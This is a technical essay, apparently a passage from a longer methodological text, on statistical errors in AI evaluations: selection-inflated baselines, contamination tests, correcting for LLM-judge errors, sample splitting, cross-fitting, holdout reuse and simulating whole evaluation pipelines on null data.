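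Selection can also inflate the baseline, as when a developer compares a new model with the best of ten earlier models on the same benchmark. If all eleven are equally good and their scores are independent, the new model comes out significantly better in a one-sided two-sample test at the nominal 5% level only about 0.03% of the time. Such a conservative test helps a developer who hopes to report no increase in a dangerous capability.

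*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes a correction for comparisons with random guessing. An evaluator who reports the best score from t prompts compares it with the expected best score from t random guessers. On 100 questions with two possible answers, the average score is 50% for one guesser and 57.5% for the best of ten.

They tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 small tasks, choosing among up to 200 sets of worked examples to put in the prompt. Of 288 best scores, 255 were above the usual chance baseline, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the best-of-t baseline. The best-of-t baseline was also a better predictor of whether a prompt would beat chance on questions held back from the search.

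Beating the expected maximum isn't yet a significant result, however. The best of ten guessers scores above 57.5% about half the time. For a test, Yauney and Mimno give the probability that the best guesser gets at least k questions right:

p = 1 − F(k − 1)^t

where F(k − 1) is the probability that one guesser gets fewer than k right. If the best of ten prompts gets 60 of 100 questions right, the usual p-value is 0.028, but the corrected one is 0.25. The formula assumes independent guessers, so it will usually be conservative for prompts that lead the same model to similar answers. It also tests only against random guessing. A model that gives the same answer to every question could pass if that answer is correct more than half the time.

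Later papers have taken up the problem in different ways. *Chasing Random* (2024), which studies methods for selecting training examples, cites the stronger baseline in its discussion but doesn't apply the formula. Much of the newer work estimates how far selection inflates the winning score, an effect known as the winner's curse. If the true qualities of the candidates have variance τ² and the measurement error has variance s², and both are normally distributed, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

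τ²/(τ² + s²)

With 100 questions, the standard error s of each prompt's measured accuracy is about 5 percentage points. If the true accuracies of ten prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring prompt will appear to beat the average by about 8 points, but only about 1 point of that lead is real.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of prediction on systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the best version. The study used 8 to 256 items for selection and a separate 600 to measure the real gain. In nine settings, the inflation was about as large as the noise model implied. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applied a correction to winning leaderboard scores, which reduced the inflation, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same bias in adaptive benchmarking.

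### Baselines predicted from other models

A baseline can also be a prediction, such as the score a new model should get on one benchmark given its score on another. The analyst fits a line to m reference models and checks whether the new model lies above it. If σ² is the variance of models around the line, the distance of a new model from the fitted line has variance

σ² × (1 + 1/m + z²/m)

where z is the number of standard deviations between the new model and the average reference model on the benchmark used for the prediction. With 20 reference models, treating the line as known raises the actual level from 5% to 5.6% for an average model, but to 11% for one that is three standard deviations above average. This matters most for frontier models, which are often more capable than all the models used to fit the line.

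Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, used a predicted baseline to test for contamination. The term usually means that a model saw the benchmark's questions during training. ConStat instead looks for its effect, a score that is higher than the model's performance on a similar benchmark would suggest. The similar benchmark can contain reworded versions of the same questions, new questions of the same kind, or questions from another benchmark for the same skill. The test works as follows:

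1. Score about 20 reference models on both benchmarks, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately, pair them by rank, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
3. Use the curve to predict the tested model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the similar one.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the excess.
5. Draw new sets of reference models and questions from the real ones, with replacement, and recompute the excess for each to get a p-value.

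In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, so its predicted score on the original is 37%. Its actual score is 72%, 35 points higher.

Step 5 accounts for the choice of reference models and questions, and recomputing the excess requires refitting the curve. Dekoninck and colleagues don't state whether they also choose the curve's smoothness again for each resample. They removed one reference model, Mistral-7b-v0.1, after their own test suggested contamination, and they don't describe repeating that decision in the bootstrap. Removing a model with suspiciously high scores tends to lower the curve and make other models look more contaminated. They kept two other suspicious models in the reference set to avoid raising the false positive rate in this way.

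To check the p-values, they ran 1,000 simulations with an uncontaminated model in each of several scenarios. The p-values were close to uniformly distributed, as they should be for a correct test. When they resampled the questions but not the reference models, the p-values clustered near 0 and 1, because the test ignored the error in the estimated curve. These simulations support the basic method, but don't show how removing a reference model affects the false positive rate.

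ConStat also detected contamination in 98% of 61 models that Dekoninck and colleagues had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. It compared the models' scores on the benchmark with their scores on newly generated questions. The best competing method detected about 71%, even with thresholds tuned on uncontaminated data that would not be available in practice.

The results are harder to interpret for models selected by their scores. Three top models on a public leaderboard had an excess of about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dekoninck and colleagues note that selection from thousands of entries could have contributed. The standard error of such a score is about 1.2 points, so if the leaderboard ranked several thousand equally good models on this benchmark alone, the top one would score around 4 points too high by chance. Selection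 could therefore explain a substantial part of the excess even if the training data contained no benchmark questions. ConStat's definition counts both selection and training on benchmark questions as contamination.

All these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. Applying the method to a current model requires getting new reference models and deciding again which of them to trust.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

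Many evaluations use a language model, called a judge, to grade the outputs of other systems. The judge's error rates are nuisance parameters, and evaluators usually estimate them from a calibration set that people have also graded.

Let π be the true share of failures among the outputs. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs it flags is then

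q = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the corrected failure rate, a formula from epidemiology known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts. People graded a separate random sample of 500 transcripts and found 40 failures. The judge flags 36 of these 40 and 23 of the 460 acceptable transcripts, so its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. The corrected failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85, or 8.2%.

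If the two error rates were known exactly, the standard error of the 8.2% would be 0.38 percentage points. Because they were estimated, it is 1.25 points. Most of this comes from the FPR, because over 90% of the transcripts are acceptable and a small error in the FPR affects all of them. Having the judge grade a million more transcripts would barely reduce the standard error, which depends mainly on the number of human labels.

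### Carrying the calibration error into the test

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test of whether a model is safe enough. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at least α, so rejecting it certifies the model. They convert α into the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly α:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

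The test certifies the model only if the judge's observed flag rate is far enough below α′. For a nominal level of 5%, it must be below

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here N is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the calibration set. The first term under the root comes from noise in the flag rate, and the other two come from errors in the estimated TPR and FPR.

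In the example, a maximum failure rate of 10% gives α′ = 13.5%. With all three terms, the flag rate must be below 11.7% for the model to be certified, so the observed 12% is too high. With only the first term, the cut-off is 12.9% and the model passes. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, a test that uses only the first term certifies the model about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

*Noisy but Valid* claims finite-sample error control in its abstract, but its theorem bounds the test's false positive rate by the nominal level plus terms that shrink only as all three sample sizes grow. Those terms matter most when failures are rare, because even a large calibration set may then contain only a few. The variance estimates can also break down. If the judge flags none of 460 acceptable outputs, the formula treats the judge's false positive rate as exactly zero, although a judge with a true rate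 of 0.3% would flag none in a quarter of such samples. Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

The judge also has to be good enough to be worth using. For large samples, they prove that the test has more power than one based on the human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/π + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − π)] / [π(1 − π)]

For the judge in the example and a true failure rate of 8%, the left side is 0.7225 and the right side is 0.7211. The judge agrees with people on about 95% of transcripts, but its 10,000 grades add almost nothing in this test.

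### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It makes no direct use of the 40 failures that people found in a random sample of 500, although these are an unbiased estimate of the failure rate by themselves. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both sources:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the labelled outputs

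In the example, people found failures in 8.0% of the labelled transcripts and the judge flagged 11.8% of them, so the estimate is 12.0% + (8.0% − 11.8%) = 8.2%. The second term removes the judge's average bias, whatever its cause, as long as the labelled transcripts are a random sample of all the transcripts.

A later version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

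A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. Here, the analyst estimates from the data that the most precise weight is about 0.57.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags without correction | 12.0% | 0.32 |
| Human labels alone | 8.0% | 1.21 |
| Correction with error rates treated as known | 8.2% | 0.38 |
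| Correction that allows for calibration error | 8.2% | 1.25 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.2% | 1.08 |
| PPI++ | 8.1% | 0.87 |

The small standard errors in the first and third rows are misleading because they leave out the judge's bias or the error in measuring it. Of the valid methods, PPI++ is the most precise, and its result is as precise as about 970 human labels would be. In general, with n labelled outputs out of N in total, the equivalent number of human labels is

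n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the judge's grades. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least about 0.4, which gives roughly 1.5 times as many effective labels when most outputs are unlabelled. Below 0.2 there is little or no benefit.

In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor judges. They defend their approach as a diagnostic tool because separate estimates of the TPR and FPR show what kind of mistake a judge makes. That helps when choosing or improving a judge, but the more powerful method seems preferable for the final test.

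The weight λ is also fitted, and it can be unstable when there are few labels. Arawjo's version pulls λ towards a more stable value and accounts for its sampling error. This version still requires at least 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends 30. If the judge agrees with people on all 30, the estimated bias and its variance are both zero, but a judge that disagrees 5% of the time would also agree on all 30 in about a fifth of samples. Arawjo therefore suggests adding two artificial disagreements per condition, one in each direction.

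### When the judge's errors differ between conditions

If a judge has the same error rates in two conditions, such as transcripts with and without pressure, the expected difference in its flag rates is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. Its errors therefore make a real effect look smaller on average, but if there is no effect, the expected difference is still zero.

This protection disappears if the error rates differ. Suppose 10% of transcripts are failures in both conditions and the judge flags 90% of them, but its false positive rate is 5% without pressure and 8% with it, perhaps because talk of deadlines looks suspicious. The expected flag rates are then 13.5% and 16.2%. A two-sided 5% test for an effect of pressure on the judge's flags is significant about 40% of the time with 1,000 transcripts in each condition, and almost always with 10,000.

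*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied this problem by asking six models about invented films, cities and scientists, under several kinds of follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer marked answers that made unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916. But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. The groups were small, and a test for unequal rates was not significant (p = 0.11).

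A direct comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. The reference rater found a difference of only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The 7.0-point gap between them had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. However, the reference rater was another language model, so these figures show that two automatic graders disagreed, not necessarily that the scorer was wrong.

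Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt. For another pair of prompts, the correction changed the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the matched cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with a much narrower interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The correction was too imprecise to use because only 48 answers per prompt were available for measuring the error rates.

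### High agreement does not prevent false positives

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then run ordinary tests on its scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges that had various biases. For pass/fail grades, the false positive rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, a level many researchers call "almost perfect". For grades on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on the usual measures.

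This is probably because low random noise makes a judge agree closely with people but also makes a small systematic bias easier to detect as an apparent effect. The 37% figure depends on the biases in the simulation, and other judges could do better or worse. In the same simulations, tests on an unbiased judge's scores kept their nominal level of 5%. But researchers need human labels from both conditions to tell whether their own judge is unbiased in each, and they can also use those labels to correct the test.

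Arawjo gives an example with 860 real essays by students learning English. The essays covered four topics, which trained human raters had scored almost equally (p = 0.47). Six language models graded the essays, and their average grades agreed with the human grades at a weighted kappa of 0.66. An ordinary test on those averages found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models graded essays on one topic too high. Correcting the test with prediction-powered inference, using 30 human-graded essays per topic, gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays for human grading, the corrected test rejected the null hypothesis in 5.0% of them.

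Using the 30 human grades per topic alone would have prevented the false finding just as well. The advantage of adding the judge is power, equivalent here to having 47 human grades per topic instead of 30. A biased judge can also hide an effect. In a synthetic example by Arawjo, a new prompt improved the writing but made it shorter, and the judge's bias toward long answers cancelled the improvement almost exactly. The corrected analysis recovered most of it.

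These corrections only work if the researcher chooses the outputs for human grading at random and doesn't use them to improve the judge. A researcher who reads the disagreements and adjusts the judge's prompt will reduce its errors on those outputs more than on the rest, so the estimated bias will be too small. Arawjo therefore requires separate data for choosing or tuning the judge. Feng and colleagues do too, but if that is impossible, they recommend correcting for the number of judges tried.

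## Fitting on one part of the data and testing on another

A laboratory can avoid most of these corrections by setting its threshold or baseline on one part of the data and testing once on the rest. If the two parts are independent, the threshold can be treated as a fixed number when testing on the second part, so the standard test applies. This is true however the laboratory chose the threshold on the first part, even if it tried a thousand candidates or revised its choice after reading the transcripts, which would be hard to repeat on simulated data.

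### Two claims about one threshold

Splitting the data removes the bias from searching, but the fitted value still has sampling error. Suppose the laboratory scores 199 unpressured transcripts and uses the tenth-highest score as its threshold, so that a new unpressured transcript has a 10/200 (5%) chance of exceeding it. It then scores 200 pressured transcripts and rejects the null hypothesis if 16 or more exceed the threshold, as it would if the unpressured rate were known to be 5%.

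The laboratory could claim that this particular threshold flags more than 5% of pressured transcripts. The test is valid for that claim, with an actual significance level of 4.4%, however far the threshold is from where the laboratory meant to put it.

Whether pressure has an effect depends on a different claim, that more than 5% of pressured transcripts exceed the true 5% threshold, which is the score that exactly 5% of all unpressured transcripts would exceed. The tenth-highest score is an estimate of that threshold, and the share of unpressured transcripts above it could easily be anywhere between 2.4% and 8.4%. The same test has an actual level of about 11% for this claim because it doesn't account for the error in the estimate, which is also the cause in the 16.6% calculation for an estimated baseline.

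The ranking argument gives a correct test of the second claim. If pressure makes no difference, all 399 scores are exchangeable. At least 19 pressured transcripts exceed the tenth-highest unpressured score only if at least 19 of the top 28 scores come from pressured transcripts, which happens about 4% of the time. With 18 flags the probability is still above 5%, so the laboratory needs 19 flags instead of 16.

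Thresholds chosen by Youden's J don't need this extra step. The laboratory measures both flag rates on the second part of the data, and if the detector is useless, the two rates are equal on average at every threshold.

### The cost in power

Halving a test set multiplies standard errors by √2. Against a known baseline of 5%, the test on 200 transcripts had 86% power to detect a doubling of the flag rate. With 100 transcripts, the test rejects the baseline only if at least 10 are flagged, and its power falls to 55%. The split doesn't have to be even. If the laboratory can set its threshold with 50 transcripts and keep 150 for the test, the power is about 75%.

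Repeating the search on shuffled labels usually wastes less data than splitting it. For example, if a detector has a true J of 0.15 at its best threshold and there are 200 transcripts in each group, splitting both groups in half gives at most 69% power, even if the first half happens to identify the best threshold. The permutation test on all the data has at least 71% power, and probably much more, because thresholds near the best one can also give a significant result.

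### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting recovers much of the lost data by rotating which part is used for testing. The laboratory divides its transcripts into, say, five folds, sets a threshold on four of them, counts the flags in the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested every fold. Every transcript then contributes to the result, but the laboratory never tests a transcript with a threshold fitted on that transcript.

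*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which the analyst can then treat the fitted quantity as known in large samples. The main one is Neyman orthogonality, which means that a small error in the fitted quantity has no first-order effect on the expected value of the statistic. In symbols, if the statistic averages m(W, η) over observations W, and η₀ is the true value of the fitted quantity η, then

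d/dλ E[m(W, η₀ + λ(η − η₀))] = 0 at λ = 0

The error in η must also shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This rate is slower than the usual 1/√n, so flexible machine learning models can meet the requirement, but many standard implementations are not guaranteed to.

Suppose harder tasks tend to put agents under more pressure. The analyst can predict both the agent's score and the amount of pressure from the task's difficulty, subtract each prediction from the actual value, and relate the two remainders. This statistic is orthogonal. If the analyst adjusts only the score, an error in that prediction directly affects the estimated effect of pressure. In the *Introduction*'s simulations, cross-fitting without orthogonality brought little benefit, and orthogonality without cross-fitting often gave unreliable inference.

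When a threshold is set at the 95th percentile, a small rise in it lowers the flag rate in proportion, so the flag rate is not orthogonal to the threshold. Cross-fitting therefore leaves the threshold's sampling error in the result.

Youden's J is orthogonal at its best threshold, meaning that small errors in the threshold barely change J, because the curve of J against the threshold has zero slope at its peak. But a useless detector has no best threshold, so the search does not converge. With two folds, the two values of J then have a correlation of about 0.19, since both tend to be high when the two searches happen to choose similar thresholds. A nominal 5% test that treats the values as independent has an actual false positive rate of roughly 6% to 7%. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole cross-fit for each shuffle corrects this.

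### Splitting each observation

If a few observations carry most of the information, a random split can leave one half with much more information than the other. Data thinning instead splits every observation. Suppose a laboratory's monitor counts suspicious actions in long transcripts, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The laboratory assigns each action to a first or second count by coin toss. The two counts are independent, each with half the original mean, so the laboratory can use the first to pick out unusual transcripts and the second to test the same transcripts.

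Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, extended this idea from Poisson and normal data to several other families. The analyst has to know the family and sometimes one of its parameters. For normal data that parameter is the variance σ², and if the analyst puts a share ε of the information in the first part but assumes a variance of v, the two parts have covariance

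ε(1 − ε)(σ² − v)

With an even split and a true variance twice the assumed one, their correlation is 1/3, and some of the selection bias returns.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that when observations are independent and come from one distribution, thinning divides the information exactly as ordinary splitting does, so it gives no more power. Thinning did better than splitting in their simulation with 42 observations, one of which held most of the information. It doesn't work for a single pass/fail outcome. The number of successes in 40 runs of a task can be thinned, but that amounts to dividing the runs into two groups.

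*Data fission* (2021) allows the two parts to depend on each other, as long as the analyst knows their joint distribution. According to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), allowing this dependence extends the approach to some models of binary data. The analyst must then run the test on the second part using its distribution given the first, and has less control over how much information each part gets.

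### The split likelihood ratio test

Ordinary large-sample theory fails for some models, for example when a variance may be zero or when a trend may bend at an unknown date. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, found a test that is valid for such models at any sample size:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Fit the full model, which allows an effect, to the first part by any method.
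3. Fit the null model to the second part by maximum likelihood.
4. Compute the likelihood of the second part under each fitted model, and divide the full model's likelihood by the null model's.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the ratio exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level.

To prove this, let q be the full model fitted to the first part, which is now a fixed distribution, and let p be the true distribution of the second part. The expected value of q/p is the integral of (q/p) × p, which is at most 1 because q is a probability distribution. Since q/p is never negative and averages at most 1, it can exceed 20 at most 5% of the time. The test divides by the best-fitting null model instead of p. If the null hypothesis is true, that model fits the second part at least as well as p does, so the test's ratio is no larger than q/p.

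The argument requires that the null model contain the true distribution and that the analyst can compute the model's maximum likelihood or an upper bound on it. The data need not be independent if the analyst can compute the likelihood of the second part given the first.

The test is very conservative in simple problems. For the mean of normal data with known variance and an even split, it rejects a true null hypothesis about 0.1% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. It also has low power. If the usual two-sided test on all the data would detect an effect 80% of the time, this test would detect it about 22% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary test on half the data.

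In harder problems, the alternatives to splitting have weaker guarantees. Wasserman and colleagues tested whether 200 data points came from one bell curve or a mixture of two, at a nominal level of 10%. The split test's actual level was near zero, and it had reasonable power once the two centres were more than two standard deviations apart. A refitted Monte Carlo test had more power and also kept its level in the simulation, but there was no proof that it always would. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, later proved that the smallest effect the split test can detect shrinks at the same rate as for the classical likelihood ratio test. This result is for large samples, and the split test can still need considerably more data.

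*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) gains some power by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and rejecting if the ratio exceeds that number divided by α. The test remains valid, but two laboratories with the same data and split can reach different conclusions.

The result also depends partly on which random split was drawn. Here the analyst can repeat the test over many splits and average the ratios, because the average still has an expected value of at most 1. For ordinary p-values from repeated splits, twice the median is a valid p-value. Reporting only the most favourable split is not valid for either method.

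### Splits that divide related items

Suppose an evaluation has 20 tasks with 10 runs each. If the laboratory chooses its threshold on five runs of every task and tests on the other five, both parts contain the same tasks, including any that happen to favour the chosen threshold. Let r be the correlation between two runs of the same task on the measure that guides the choice. The averages of the two parts then have correlation

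r / [r + (1 − r)/5]

With r = 0.3, this is 0.68, so about two-thirds of a chance advantage in the first part carries over to the second. The split is fine for a claim about these 20 tasks alone, but a claim about this kind of task in general requires all the runs and reworded versions of a task to be in the same part.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they have several recordings from one patient. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of models for Parkinson's disease, therefore resamples people rather than individual voice recordings when it computes the uncertainty in its comparisons.

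### Using a held-out set repeatedly

A held-out set gradually stops being independent when researchers use its results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with pure noise. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 features each and random labels, then split them evenly into a training set and a held-out set. They kept only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. They then predicted the label by a vote among the 500 remaining features with the strongest correlations in the training set.

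No classifier can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on random labels, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set. With 10,000 points, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the result would be overwhelmingly significant in a naive test. Each check of a feature had only a small effect. The chosen features had an average correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels by chance, and combining 500 of them is enough to produce 63% accuracy.

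Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits what researchers learn from each use of the held-out data. If the training and held-out results are close, it returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with added noise, and after a set number of these cases it stops returning results. It prevented overfitting in their experiment, but they used less noise than the proof requires. By their formula, the proven guarantee needs about two million held-out items to answer ten questions, allowing for one case of overfitting, with an error of at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

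Another of their results is more practical for small evaluations. If researchers have received only k yes-or-no answers from the held-out set, those answers can lead them to at most 2^k different tests, so the false positive rate is at most 2^k times the nominal level. After three such answers, a final test at the 0.6% level has an overall false positive rate of at most 5%. The bound grows much faster if researchers see exact scores.

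### Treating cross-validation folds as independent

Cross-validation rotates the data like cross-fitting. It trains a model on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this for every fold. The scores from the folds aren't independent, because any two training sets overlap when there are more than two folds, and repeating the procedure with new folds also reuses the same data for testing. Researchers often apply a t-test that assumes the scores are independent anyway.

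Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, in *Cross-validation* (2021), found cases where the usual 95% intervals miss the true error two to three times as often as they should. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that such intervals contained the true value only about 55% of the time on 1,833 real datasets.

A common correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/J + (test size/training size) instead of 1/J, where J is the number of scores. For ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, this raises the multiplier from 0.01 to 0.121 and divides the t-statistic by about 3.5. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) cautions that the correction is only approximate. Cross-validation is still useful for estimating performance. In the experiments in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), a single run identified the better of two algorithms far more often than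 the corrected test could confirm it.

*Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the number of cross-validation folds and repetitions affects significance. The researchers built pairs of classifiers with no systematic difference in quality. In each fold, they trained one logistic regression, then added a random vector to its coefficients to make the first classifier and subtracted the same vector to make the second. They did this for brain scans from three datasets, with 2 to 50 folds and 1 to 10 repetitions, and ran each setup 100 times.

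On the largest dataset, increasing the repetitions from 1 to 10 raised the share of significant paired t-tests by 49 percentage points on average. Increasing the folds from 2 to 50 raised it by 7 points. The corrected t-test gave fewer significant results, but its results still depended on the setup. McNemar's and DeLong's tests, which pool the predictions from all folds, were less sensitive to the number of folds.

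These shares aren't strictly false positive rates, and Jafrasteh and colleagues call them "positive rates". Adding a particular vector may work better than subtracting it, so some of the significant differences could be real. The strong evidence against the t-test is that the shares increase with repetition, even though ten rearrangements of the same scans contain no new patients. The team also compared five ordinary classifiers on the largest dataset, using 100 combinations of test and setup, and no pair differed significantly in all 100. A researcher could therefore often get the conclusion they preferred by choosing the setup.

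### Choosing between splitting, refitting and fresh data

- **Refit or reshuffle all the data** if code can repeat every fitting and selection step, and the laboratory trusts the null model or the exchangeability of the labels. This usually gives the most power.
- **Split the data by task or another independent unit** if people made some of the choices by judgement, or if the null model is doubtful. Test once, and include the sampling error of the fitted value if the claim is about the true threshold or baseline. If standard theory fails but a likelihood is available, use the split likelihood ratio test, provided there is enough data to afford the loss of power.
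- **Collect fresh data** if the held-out part has already influenced the choices, or if there are too few independent units to divide. New runs of the old tasks are enough only if the claim is about those tasks.

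## Running the whole evaluation on data with no effect

Refitting, reshuffling and splitting each correct for particular choices. Most evaluations involve many choices, so a laboratory that has corrected for some may have missed others. It can check with pipeline-level simulation, which means running the complete evaluation many times on null data (data known to contain no effect) and counting the false positives.

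### A test of brain-imaging software

In the best-known example, from neuroscience, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson (2016) took brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest and pretended they had been doing a task at certain times. They used common software packages to look for brain activity that followed the timing of the task. Nobody had done a task, so they counted every significant result as a false positive. They ran about three million group analyses with different settings. With some settings, up to 70% of the analyses gave a false positive, although the nominal rate was 5%.

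The software can test either the height of a peak in activity or the size of a cluster, a connected region where activity exceeds an initial cut-off. According to *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, the height tests had acceptable false positive rates, and the size tests failed only when the initial cut-off was low. The software's formula for the size of chance clusters is an approximation, and theory already implied that it would fail at low cut-offs.

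Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary titled *Cluster failure*, point out that the results also depend heavily on the spatial resolution to which the software resamples the scans. Eklund's team used the default of 2 millimetres without discussing it. A measured false positive rate therefore applies only to the exact settings that produced it.

*Cluster failure revisited* acknowledges that researchers have also disputed whether resting scans are valid null data. A resting brain is still active, so some of the "false" positives could in principle reflect real activity. Other groups reproduced some of the results, but they used the same scans and scripts, so their work doesn't settle this objection.

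### The procedure

For an AI evaluation, the procedure is as follows:

1. List every step that used the data. This includes dropping items, choosing prompts, setting the threshold, correcting for the judge's errors, estimating the baseline and deciding when to stop collecting data. Include options that the laboratory tried and abandoned.
2. Write down the null hypothesis, including what may still vary when it is true.
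3. Generate a null dataset in the form the raw data had before any filtering.
4. Run every listed step on it, and record the final p-value and whether the evaluation would have reported an effect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for example 1,000 times. The share of runs that report an effect is an estimate of the actual level.
6. Repeat the simulation for several plausible values of the nuisance parameters, and report the highest rate as well as the average.
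7. Plant effects of known size in the null data and run the evaluation again. The share of runs that detect them is an estimate of the power.

Any decision a person made by judgement has to become a rule a computer can follow, such as "keep the prompt with the highest flag rate". If that is impossible, the simulation leaves out part of the search, and the actual false positive rate may be higher than the measured one.

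Filtering is easy to overlook because it happens before the test. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent twice on each of 300 tasks, once with pressure and once without. A detector flags 10% of transcripts in both conditions, and flags on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The laboratory drops the 30 tasks whose unpressured run was flagged, reasoning that they can't show an effect of pressure. In the remaining 270 tasks, none of the unpressured runs is flagged, but about 19 of the pressured runs are. The difference is highly significant in a paired test, even though pressure has no effect.

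Shuffling the labels after filtering the tasks gives the same wrong answer. If the laboratory instead shuffles the labels on all 300 tasks and then filters again, the shuffled datasets also show about 19 flags in one group and none in the other, so the real result is no longer unusual. A better design uses one unpressured run to filter the tasks and a second one for the comparison.

### How many runs are enough

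The measured false positive rate has its own chance error. If the actual level is 5%, its standard error with 1,000 independent runs is

√(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) = 0.69 percentage points

When the actual false positive rate is 5%, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.69 percentage points with 1,000 simulation runs and 0.22 points with 10,000. A simulation with 1,000 runs therefore can't reliably distinguish an actual level of 5% from one of 6%, but one with 10,000 runs can.

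Far fewer runs are enough to find a serious fault. A pipeline with an actual level of 60% would report an effect in about 12 of 20 null runs. If a pipeline reports no effect in any of the 20, the laboratory can rule out an actual level above 14% with 95% confidence. Twenty runs may be all the laboratory can afford if each one requires new transcripts from a large model.

Generating a large pool of transcripts once and drawing each null dataset from it can save money. The standard error then reflects only the random draws, not the limited size of the pool. For example, the three million brain-imaging analyses all drew on the same 499 people.

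### Sources of null data

| Source | What it preserves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real data with permuted labels | The real scores, tasks and judge errors | Differences between conditions that the null hypothesis allows, such as a judge that is stricter in one of them |
| Two sets of runs of one model | The full process from prompt to final score, and the noise between runs | Variation between tasks, prompts and judges, if both sets use the same ones |
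| Simulated item scores | Any structure that the analyst specifies, over a range of nuisance values | Steps that need real text, and any structure that the analyst left out |
| Randomized networks | The architecture and the inputs | Irrelevant structure that a network acquires in training |

Shuffling the condition labels works for comparisons between two conditions, provided the shuffles respect the structure of the data. The laboratory can also collect two sets of runs from the same model without pressure, label one set "pressured", and put both through the complete evaluation. This second method is the closest equivalent to scanning people at rest, and it can reveal faults in software, filtering or grading that simulated scores would miss.

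Simulation is the only practical source of scores when the laboratory needs to vary the unknown parameters. The simulated scores have to allow for tasks of varying difficulty. To simulate flags, for example, the laboratory can draw each task's flag rate from a beta distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1, and then draw each run's flag using its task's rate. With parameters 0.117 and 2.217, the average rate is 5% and the flags from two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3.

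The result depends on exactly what the null hypothesis says about the tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks with 10 runs each per condition, and the laboratory uses an ordinary two-sample test that treats all runs as independent. At a nominal two-sided level of 5%, the approximate actual levels are:

| What is true when there is no effect | Actual level |
|---|---|
| The two conditions use different tasks | 31% |
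| They use the same tasks, and pressure changes no task's flag rate | 1.9% |
| They use the same tasks, and pressure raises some flag rates and lowers others, with an average change of zero | 13% |

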